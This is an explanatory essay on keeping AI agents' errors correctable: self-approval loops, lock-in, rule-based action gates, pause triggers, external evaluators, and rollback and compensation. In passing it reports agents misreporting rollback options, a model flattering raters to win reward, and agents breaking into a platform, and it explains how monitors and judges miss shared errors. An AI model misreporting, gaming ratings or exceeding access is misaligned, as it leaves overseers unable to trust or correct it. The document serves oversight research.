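Some corrections are technically impossible. If the shop has deleted the only record of delivery dates, it can't work out which old refunds were late. If the agent has sent a customer's address to a stranger, a software update can't undo the disclosure.

Other corrections, like recovering a year of refunds, are possible but too costly. They can become feasible again if the organisation finds more money, someone with more authority steps in, or a new tool makes the work cheaper.

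A correction can also be easy to make, and still be in the option space under the formula, while nobody recognises that it is needed. The forum post describes an organisation that discovers it has no options left, but one that relies on its own system's approval may have many options and no reason to look for them.

Operators can mistake one of these situations for another, as Jason Lemkin might have done when Replit's agent wrongly told him that he could not restore his database. An unrecognised correction can also become impractical, because dependencies on the uncorrected output continue to form in the meantime.

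### How dependencies build up and expire

Some dependencies form outside the shop's systems. Once a customer has spent a refund, the shop can only ask for the money back. Others form in the agent's memory, where lessons drawn from affected cases can remain after the original bad rule is gone. Other software may also come to depend on the mistake. If the agent labels late refunds as warranty claims, the accounting and stock systems may both start to count that label. Correcting it then breaks both systems, and their developers never knew about the original mistake.

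Customers' habits change more slowly, but engineers cannot reset them. A customer who has been allowed to return three kettles late will see a refusal as a broken promise, regardless of the policy.

The shop can also lose the staff who could take over from the agent. Suppose three clerks used to process refunds by hand. After the agent has handled refunds for a year, two of them have left and the third is out of practice and doesn't know the current software. The refund error is the same as before, but switching off the agent during the repair is now much harder.

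Rewriting the returns policy to match the agent's behaviour, by contrast, makes the correction no more expensive but hides the need for it.

The forum post does not consider that dependencies also disappear. Customers forget, developers replace old programs, and the finance team writes a new budget every year. If *a* new dependencies form each week and a fraction δ of the existing ones expires, their number levels off at

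*a*/δ

If ten new dependencies form each week and 5% of the existing ones expire, there are never more than 200. At €50 each, repairing them all costs at most €10,000, which the shop can afford however long it waits.

Dependencies may not expire if their parts have to fit each other. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert traces the standard railway gauge, the distance between the rails, to horse-drawn coal carts in northern England. None of the original equipment is still in use, but the gauge is, because any new wheels or track have to fit what is already there. Similarly, a developer who replaces the shop's stock system will probably make the new one read the same incorrect label, because the accounts still use it.

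### Irreversible operations and the speed of change

The FIT project behind the forum post uses the term irreversible operation for a change that permanently removes some corrections from the option space. It distinguishes four types:

- A tempo-escalating operation permanently raises the speed at which important changes take effect.
- A rollback-removing operation takes away the means of returning to an earlier state, sometimes through neglect, as when staff stop making backups.
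- A control-transferring operation gives decisions to a person or component that nobody can audit or overrule in time.
- A diversity-collapsing operation removes the alternatives, for example by making the shop depend on a single model.

Deleting the last backup clearly fits the definition, but many of the project's other examples are difficult but possible to reverse. A company that releases changes too quickly can slow down, and one with a single supplier can look for a second. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that irreversibility is a matter of degree. Farmers who clear an old forest can't bring it back, but a similar-looking forest with a different ecology may grow in its place. For most changes, estimating how much harder they make later corrections is more useful than deciding whether they are irreversible.

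The project's argument about speed is easier to quantify. If developers make changes at a constant rate, the number they make while an error remains in the system is

changes exposed = changes per day × days to correct the error

With 200 changes a day and a ten-day delay, 2,000 changes are exposed. A team that doubles its speed has to halve the delay to keep this number constant.

The delay grows if reviewers can't keep up. If they finish 150 reviews a day while developers make 200 changes, the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 3,000 after 60 days. A change made that day waits 20 days for review, and developers make another 4,000 changes in the meantime.

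Most exposed changes may have nothing to do with the error. Suppose a program has 10,000 parts, each change adds one part, and each new part relies on 20 existing ones chosen at random. If one part is faulty at the start, the expected number of affected parts, including the original, after the program has grown from *N*₀ to *N* parts is about

(*N*/*N*₀)²⁰

After ten days, the program has 12,000 parts, and the error is expected to affect about 38 of them, including the part where it began. After one day, the program has 10,200 parts, and the expected number is about 1.5. Correcting the error after one day instead of ten therefore leaves about 75 times fewer dependent parts to repair. Real programs are less uniform, because many parts rely on a few central ones. A fault in a function that calculates dates could affect far more than 38 parts, while a fault in the text of one email might affect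 no others.

### Lock-in and its critics

Economists have studied for decades how an early choice can become too costly to leave. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) examines technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In one version of the model, which Puffert reproduces, a person who adopts technology A after *n* others have adopted it receives a benefit of 10 + 0.1*n*, while the benefit for technology B is 4 + 0.3*n*.

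The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. That choice raises A's benefit, so the second person chooses it too, and so does everyone after them. If they had all chosen B, its benefit would have caught up with A's after 30 adoptions. After 90, the next person would have received 31 from B, compared with 19 from A after the same number of adoptions. Each person made the best choice available at the time, but the group ended up with the worse technology.

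Switching also becomes harder. At the start, a subsidy of 7 would persuade the first person to choose B. After 90 adoptions of A, B is still worth only 4 to anyone who chooses it alone, so the subsidy would have to exceed 15. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that small subsidies have no effect once one technology has locked in. The same would apply to a correction, because a developer who writes a new program for the shop gains more by accepting the incorrect label as more of the other programs use it.

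The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), David attributes its success to three conditions. Typists' training had to match their machines' layout, each additional QWERTY user made the layout more attractive to others, and typists could not easily unlearn it. By the 1890s, new typewriter designs no longer needed QWERTY to prevent jamming, but their makers adopted it anyway because changing a keyboard cost much less than retraining typists.

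In David's account, the parts of a system that are easy to change adapt to the parts that are hard to change. At the refund shop, the written policy is much easier to change than the expectations of thousands of customers, so the managers may rewrite the policy to fit the error, even if they would have rejected late refunds had anyone asked them at the start.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) dispute that QWERTY was a mistake. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they found virtually no evidence that it is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak layout. According to Puffert, the studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that retraining typists would cost more than it gained. The case shows that a standard can persist because people have adapted to it, and that persistence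 alone is not evidence that the standard is bad.

In Puffert's summary, Liebowitz and Margolis also argue more generally that if removing an inferior standard costs more than it gains, keeping it is efficient. If removal is worth the cost, somebody can usually profit by organising it, so standards worth removing should rarely persist. By this argument, the shop should leave an error alone if correcting it would cost more than it would save. That may be right once the dependencies exist, but the shop still loses money it could have saved by finding the error earlier. Puffert replies that lock-in typically involves people who could not foresee the consequences of their early choices.

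British coal wagons are a better example of a costly error that persisted. Research that Puffert cites found that replacing the small, outdated wagons with larger ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them or to pay high compensation, so the railways could not make the change profitably. The small wagons remained until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War, mainly because no one had authority over the whole system before then. An engineer who finds an error in the refund agent may face the same problem if the accounts, the stock system and the returns policy each belong to a different department.

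### The value of waiting

An organisation can pay to keep its options open, for example by maintaining a fallback it hopes never to use. Arrow and Fisher, and independently Henry, worked out in 1974 when this is worth the cost. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result for a choice between preserving land and developing it. Development is irreversible, and its future benefit is uncertain. If *B* is the benefit in the second period, the value of keeping the choice open is

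E[max *B*] − max E[*B*]

The first term is the expected benefit if the owner learns the facts before choosing. The second is the expected benefit of the option that looks best on average without those facts. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the facts.

Suppose the shop could save €40,000 a year by closing its manual refund desk, and it could not reopen the desk later. The managers think there is an 80% chance that the agent is reliable. If it is not, closing the desk will lead to a net loss of €250,000 in the second year. They compare three plans over two years:

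| Plan | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Close the desk now | 40,000 + 0.8 × 40,000 − 0.2 × 250,000 = €22,000 |
| Keep the desk in both years | €0 |
| Keep it for a year, then close it if the agent has proved reliable | 0.8 × 40,000 = €32,000 |

Waiting is the best plan, although it gives up a guaranteed saving in the first year. In Fisher's formula, the second-year choice is worth €32,000 if the shop has the information. Without the information, the shop would do best to keep the desk, which adds no value, so keeping the choice open is worth €32,000.

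This value depends entirely on learning whether the agent is reliable. If the agent's own model approves almost everything, the managers will learn almost nothing from a year of approvals. They would do better to close the desk at once, with an expected result of €22,000 and a 20% chance of a large loss. Self-judging can therefore lead managers to give up a fallback even if they know the approvals are worthless. In this example, an independent audit that settled the question within the year would be worth up to €10,000 more than closing the desk now.

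Waiting can also remove options. In the OECD's example of climate policy, money spent on reducing emissions may be impossible to recover, but the warming that occurs during a delay is also impossible to reverse. If the shop already suspects an error, more things can come to depend on that error while the shop investigates. Temporarily limiting late refunds may be better than making a full correction or investigating for another month.

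It is unclear how much the lost flexibility matters in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about how much the forests were worth. For a shop with a cheap agent and small refunds, the size of the errors may matter much more than the lost flexibility.

### The dilemma of control

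In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the other half of the dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In Collingridge's example of the car, as Croy retells it, the design was easy to change in 1908, but nobody could predict its effect on air quality. Decades later the effects were obvious, but too much depended on cars to change them easily.

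Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, and if the mistake does little harm that can soon be undone. The refund agent's self-approval fails the first condition, even if each refund is small.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money. A developer who can't predict a technology's harms can't know how much to spend on detecting and reversing them. An urgent project may reasonably accept less flexibility, and some mistakes will be too minor to justify the expense. Croy therefore recommends developing some easily corrected designs, but not requiring every design to be easy to correct. He also points out that developers can usually predict some of a technology's effects. Someone who introduced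 an electric car in 1990 could predict its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could predict the effects of cars.

The shop is in a similar position, because it knows how human refund desks have failed and can test the agent on old cases. But the dilemma still applies to errors that only appear in use. Let *D* be the time until somebody detects an error, *R* the time needed to repair it, and *W* the time until the repair becomes unaffordable. The shop can correct the error only if

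*D* + *R* < *W*

Faster changes shorten *W* because dependencies form sooner. A judge that shares the agent's misreading lengthens *D*. A company that automates both the work and its approval may shorten *W* and lengthen *D* at the same time, which is the most plausible way for a self-confirmation loop to make a correction infeasible.

### Beliefs that come back from users

People outside the loop can detect an error only if their judgment remains independent of the system. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that language models could weaken this independence. Models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. According to the hypothesis, a population can become confident in a false belief and barely revise it when faced with contrary evidence.

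In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes new, imperfect measurements in each round. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each user's stated belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. Neither side realises that the other's belief already includes its own earlier one, so both count the same evidence repeatedly. A false belief locks in if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

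The left side is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81. After 25 trips, the repeated evidence has only 0.5% of its original weight, and new measurements lead the group to the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and after 25 trips the same evidence has about 117 times its original weight. Chance errors in the first measurements then outweigh everything the users learn later, while the users continue to grow more confident.

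Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, so even millions of users may not be enough to meet the condition. If the AI gives all its users together the weight of one fully trusted person, (*N* − 1)λ₁ is 1. Lock-in then requires λ₂ to exceed 1, which means that users trust the AI more than their own judgment. The model also leaves out fact-checkers and other outside sources, which the researchers acknowledge could pull the group away from lock-in.

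They also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-nano played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. These people consulted an authority, played by the same model, that they believed was an expert but that only combined their own opinions. On all four topics, the group ended close to one extreme of the scale, although the simulated people received no new facts. Because one model played every role, its own leanings may explain part of the result.

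The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. The researchers measured how varied the ideas were in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. On moral, political and religious topics, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates, although the result for one update depended on the measure. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six analyses pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

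Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks, so people write to it more about those. People's messages to a chatbot also aren't the same as their beliefs, and a loss of variety counts as lock-in only if it resists contrary evidence. The study therefore gives little reason to think that models have already locked in false beliefs. Its mathematical model is more useful as a warning about human review. If the shop's reviewers learn what counts as a good refund from the agent's explanations, extra reviewers will provide less independent evidence than they would if they had learned it separately.

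### Withdrawing or replacing a model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests before the release looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

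This was at least partly a self-confirmation loop, because a model can influence its ratings by flattering the people who give them, and the test results helped get the update approved for release. But OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because users complained publicly, the previous version was still available to it, and few people or programs had yet adapted to the new one.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been available for fifteen months, and some users had become attached to its manner. Many protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Removing it was technically simple, but the company was not willing to lose users' goodwill. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the users' attachment delayed the removal by about six months.

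The comparison is imperfect because users got back a model they knew in April but received a different one in August. A user's attachment to a model also doesn't show that the model is faulty. Still, the contrast fits the idea that habits make a later withdrawal harder, and the April case shows that some self-confirming errors can be undone.

A firm can become dependent on a model even if the model never judges its own outputs. Suppose the firm picks a model because it is cheap, then writes its instructions, tests and other software to suit that model. Replacing the model later means redoing much of that work.

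Ordinary commercial decisions alone can produce this kind of costly dependency, so a company's inability to leave its model supplier supports the forum post's claim only if self-approval helped create or hide the problem.

### What self-judging adds

Humans also approve mistakes that others then build on, and organisations often don't need to undo them. They can fix an error forward, changing what happens next without restoring an earlier state. The shop does this if it enforces the eligibility check but writes off the old refunds. Rollback becomes necessary mainly when the present state is causing harm, as with a memory full of false records, or when nobody knows which later changes are safe.

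New tools can also reduce the work needed to make corrections. Updating three programs to use a new refund label might take a developer a week, but a coding agent could do it in an afternoon. In the formula, this lowers *r* for each dependency, so the option space can grow even while dependencies accumulate. The benefit is smaller if the coding agent also approves its own repairs, since each repair may then introduce another error.

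Some constraints are useful. A rule that blocks refunds without an eligibility check limits what the agent can do but makes errors less likely, and a common keyboard layout lets typists use any machine. The number of constraints is therefore a poor measure of whether an organisation is losing control of its system. A constraint is harmful when it makes a needed correction harder without providing a comparable benefit.

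Self-judging can delay the discovery of an error. Suppose an error affects 20 cases a day, and an independent reviewer reads 1% of all cases and recognises the error in 80% of the affected ones it reads. The expected number of detections is 20 × 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.16 a day, so the first takes about six days on average. At 200 changes a day, about 1,250 changes are exposed to the error before then. A judge that shares the agent's misreading can read every case and never find the error. If the next outside check is a quarterly audit, the error lasts 45 days on average, and 9,000 changes are exposed. A human reviewer with the same misreading would cause the same delay, because the delay comes from the reviewer's lack of independence.

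The same judge can also block the correction. If an engineer teaches the agent to count the return period from delivery, a judge that counts from purchase will mark the correct answers as failures. The consistency gate described earlier likewise kept true records out of mostly false memory stores. The shop can override its gate only if someone with the authority to do so trusts the engineer more than the score.

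In one respect, automated approval can make errors easier to correct. Fifty clerks may each have misread the policy in a different way and kept few notes, whereas the agent's cases are all in a log and many contain the same mistake. Once the shop has a judge that applies the policy correctly, it can recheck a year of refunds overnight and list every affected customer, provided the log recorded the delivery dates and the shop has not deleted it.

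## Breaking the loop and keeping corrections possible

To stop its late refunds from becoming permanent, the shop could make the judge less dependent on the agent, stop using the judge's score to decide what the agent may do, slow the build-up of dependencies, or make sure it can still undo earlier work. The best experiments concern rules that block forbidden actions. Almost nobody has measured how well an agent's operators can recover once an error has spread.

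### Weakening the coupling

Judging outputs in a fresh conversation, pooling rewards from several models and requiring unanimous review of stored lessons make the judge's errors less like the agent's, but none makes the judge fully independent. Verified answers come from outside the loop, but someone has to supply them, preferably early.

An AI company may need an outside organisation as its independent judge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, which is too late for problems that arise during training or internal use. It gives the example of OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

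In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

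A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. This is close to using the system's real errors to measure *b*, the share of wrong outputs that a judge passes.

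Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for the six-week pilot and has editorial control over its report. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

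OpenAI can therefore influence the evidence, but it doesn't write the conclusions. Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its findings, so readers will see some of that influence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that has four months at OpenAI and a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. For example, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

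Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December 2026, so it is too early to know what such assessors find that internal tests miss. OpenAI gets a more independent verdict from Transluce, which can also take its concerns to OpenAI's executives and the safety committee. But Transluce's published terms don't let it stop a release.

### Rules that check an action before it runs

A rule-based gate decides whether to allow an action without using the agent's score of its own output. When the refund agent tries to make a payment, a short program looks up the delivery date and rejects the payment if more than thirty days have passed, regardless of the agent's confidence or the tone of its reply.

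Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer service desk. Like the shop's payment tool, the airline's tools carry out any well-formed instruction, even one the written policy forbids. Without gates, 78% of the observed failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, left the database in a wrong state with no error message.

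Each gate is a function of the proposed tool call and the current state of the database:

*g*(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

A gate doesn't call a model or change any data. If it rejects a tool call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The researchers wrote four gates. The first blocks cancellations that break the rules on fares, timing, insurance or flights already taken. The second blocks changes to the number of passengers, the third blocks incorrect baggage changes, and the fourth blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read during the current session.

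The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each with and without the gates. Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the gates to 105 (42.0%) with them. When they repeated the experiment with fifteen new runs per task, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by five points, which could be chance. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%, so the agent also became more reliable.

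To check the gates themselves, the researchers compared each rejected call with the reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if that solution also avoided the call:

| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |

The cancellation gate produced most of the gain, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate blocked legitimate changes nearly every time it acted. A program applies a rule consistently even when the rule is wrong, so the shop would have to audit its gates too. If the agent's own model wrote the rule, the gate could also reproduce the agent's misreading of the policy.

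In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 runs, compared with at most one of 16 for agents without them. The cancellation gate checks the database, so the customer's false claims can't affect its result.

Blocking a wrong action does not always lead the agent to a right one. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times. With the more capable GPT-5.2, the gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.4 to 20.8 points. The researchers did not repeat this experiment, and the agent did worse on three tasks where gates acted.

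The gates did not help at a simulated retail desk whose tools already reject forbidden actions. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks, largely because a badly written gate blocked corrected attempts that the tool would have accepted. The shop could therefore build the date check into the payment tool and skip the separate gate.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the results may overstate how well such gates work on new tasks. They also did not test whether a more forceful prompt would work as well. Part of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives after a rejection rather than from the block itself.

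Rule-based gates cover only conditions that someone can write as a rule and a program can check against the available data. A program can count the days since delivery, but it cannot decide whether a customer whose mother was in hospital deserves an exception. The data also have to be right, so the shop should prevent the agent from editing the delivery date or any other field that a gate uses.

### Pausing after repeated disagreement

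For decisions that no rule covers, the shop can compare the agent's self-evaluation with an outside evaluation. The forum post proposes pausing deployment if the two differ by more than a set amount in several consecutive evaluations, and resuming only after a person signs off. The proposal requires a pause because a team can ignore a warning.

Suppose an evaluation is one closed case that both the agent's model and an outside auditor mark. Let *p* be the probability that they disagree on a case, and *k* the number of consecutive disagreements that triggers the pause. If the cases are independent, the average number of evaluations before a pause is

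(1 − *p*ᵏ) / (*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*))

The choice of *k* is a trade-off between false alarms and delay. The table assumes that the judges disagree on 10% of cases when the system is healthy and 50% after a fault.

| Consecutive disagreements required | Evaluations per false alarm | Evaluations until a pause after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 30 |

If the shop paused after three disagreements in a row and audited twenty cases a day, it would have a false alarm about every eight weeks and would usually pause within a day of such a fault. If it audited only one case a week, the pause would come after about fourteen weeks. Disagreements may come in clusters, for example when a new product raises questions the policy doesn't answer, which would make false alarms more frequent.

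A fault that affects only a small part of the work is harder to notice. If kettles make up 5% of the cases and only they are affected, the overall disagreement rate rises from 10% to 12%, and the pause comes after about 660 evaluations. If the shop counts consecutive disagreements separately for each product, the pause comes after about 14 kettle cases, or 280 evaluations in all. Separate counts don't produce more false alarms in total, as long as every product has a 10% disagreement rate when there is no fault.

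An error that both judges share never triggers the pause. If the auditor also counts the return period from purchase, the two agree on every customer the agent wrongly turns away. An operator tired of pauses could create the same problem by adjusting one judge to match the other, which would remove the disagreement without fixing the error.

### Keeping changes within reach of review

The forum post suggests three metrics for whether an organisation can still correct its system:

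- Validation lag is the time from a change taking effect to the end of its evaluation.
- The rollback drill pass rate is the share of rehearsed rollbacks that succeed within set limits on recovery time and lost data.
- The gate bypass rate is the share of irreversible operations for which staff skipped a required gate.

For the refund agent, the figures for one quarter might look like this:

| Metric | What happened | Result |
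|---|---|---|
| Validation lag | Staff finished evaluating five changes after 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 days | Mean 6 days, median 3 |
| Rollback drill pass rate | Three of four drills restored the agent and its memory within four hours and lost less than a day of records | 75% |
| Gate bypass rate | Staff skipped the gate for 2 of 20 irreversible operations | 10% |

The median doesn't show that one change waited 18 days, and that change may have been the most complicated one. The shop should also include changes that are still waiting, because otherwise the average can look good while reviewers are falling behind. Four drills are also weak evidence, because a procedure that works 75% of the time has a 32% chance of passing all four.

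A self-confirmation loop can improve two of these figures without making the system safer. If the agent's model approves each change, validation takes seconds, and staff have little reason to bypass a gate that lets almost everything through. The lag is therefore informative only if the shop measures it until an independent evaluation is finished. A successful drill shows that engineers can restore the software and data, but not that customers will accept the old policy again.

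The FIT project behind the post also proposes safeguards for irreversible operations. One, called "slow authority", requires a minimum delay, approval from two people and a written reason that others can audit. Another, the "guaranteed rollback window", is a period after each such change when the operators commit to keeping rollback possible and rehearse it. For example, if the shop closed its manual refund desk, it could keep the clerks and their software available for three months.

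Another proposal keeps the system running but temporarily stops it from committing irreversible effects. The refund agent could read messages and prepare refunds while the payments waited in a queue. This suspension would start when three conditions hold:

1. The system's own confidence, and not outside evidence, decides most of its actions.
2. New outside constraints hardly change its behaviour.
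3. It commits irreversible effects faster than people can correct them.

The project checks the last condition with the same calculation it uses for exposed changes. If an agent pays 30 refunds an hour and correcting an error takes eight hours, the agent makes 240 payments before anyone can stop the error.

These proposals are supported by a theoretical argument and experiments with toy systems, but no clean evidence from real systems. It is still unclear how to set the thresholds for a suspension. Delays also have drawbacks. Honest customers wait longer for their money, and a reviewer with 240 payments in the queue may approve them all at once. If slow authority applied to repairs as well, it would prolong the errors it is supposed to limit. The shop could avoid this by letting any manager tighten a check immediately and requiring two people only when a check is loosened.

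There is more practical experience with stopping a system quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research. It stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
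2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks a model for output, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Reddy and colleagues' gates instead allow an action if the gate crashes, which keeps work going but removes the protection. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

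The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring model decides to intervene, so fast halting shortens the repair but not the detection time *D*. An agent that makes one tool call a second could make 35 more calls in 35 seconds, but it could make 864,000 if the monitors missed the problem for ten days.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. *Revisable by Design*, a theoretical paper from April 2026, distinguishes the agent's context from the outside world. Operators can always restore an earlier context by deleting the later text, but they can restore the world only as far as the agent's actions allow. The paper calls an action reversible if another action exactly cancels it. Looking up an order changes nothing, so it needs no reversal. A shop can reverse a change to an order's label by restoring the old label, but it has no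 action that takes back money a customer has spent.

When exact reversal is impossible, a system can use a compensating action, which makes up for an earlier action without erasing it. The idea comes from the saga pattern, a 1987 database method. *POLAR* (2026) describes how recent systems apply it to agents. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. Suppose the refund agent issues a return label, reserves a replacement kettle and then finds that the payment has failed. The software would release the kettle first and then cancel the label. STRATUS keeps a list of actions taken so that a separate undo agent can reverse them.

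*POLAR* also presents its own system. Before the agent acts, the system works out a sequence of tool calls that should reverse the proposed one, so a reviewer can inspect the recovery plan before approving the action. If the action does not look reversible enough, the system rejects it. The tested version compared the plan with the state before the action but did not fully simulate the state afterwards, so a plan can look sound and still fail when used.

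In the Replit case, the agent wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes giving each tool call a declared reversibility class, so that the agent doesn't make that judgment itself. The paper addresses disclosure explicitly, since deleting a sent message doesn't make the recipient forget it. A declaration helps only if its source is reliable. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, already has labels for read-only and destructive tools, but its specification warns operators not to trust labels from untrusted sources.

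Restoring an earlier state can also cause new errors. Suppose the agent pays a €40 refund, and the software crashes before recording the payment. If engineers restore the state from a minute earlier, the agent sees an unpaid refund and pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent studies found this kind of problem in systems that don't record which outside effects they have already caused. ACRFence logs these effects, but someone must first identify them as irreversible. Planarian saves the local state and runs compensating actions for changes elsewhere, which works only if such actions exist and succeed.

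Operators also have to decide what the agent should remember after a rollback. If it remembers nothing, it may repeat the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps its whole context may act as if the reversed actions were still in effect. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together but keeps a separate memory of the failed attempts. This memory can preserve an error if the agent's own model judges which attempts failed. For example, if the refund agent counts from the wrong date, it might record a correct refund as a failed attempt and avoid it next time.

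There is little evidence on how well any of this works after an error has spread. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state and found that only 27, all from 2025 or later, offered any form of rollback. It found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted stored data succeeded or what resources it required.

The shop could measure this for its own agent in a rollback drill. Staff would put a false lesson into a copy of the agent's memory, run the agent on that copy with simulated customers for a week, and then ask engineers who don't know the lesson's wording to remove its effects. The shop could estimate how hard recovery is from the hours the engineers need, the correct records they lose and the number of wrong refunds afterwards. Repeating the drill after a simulated month would show how quickly recovery gets harder.
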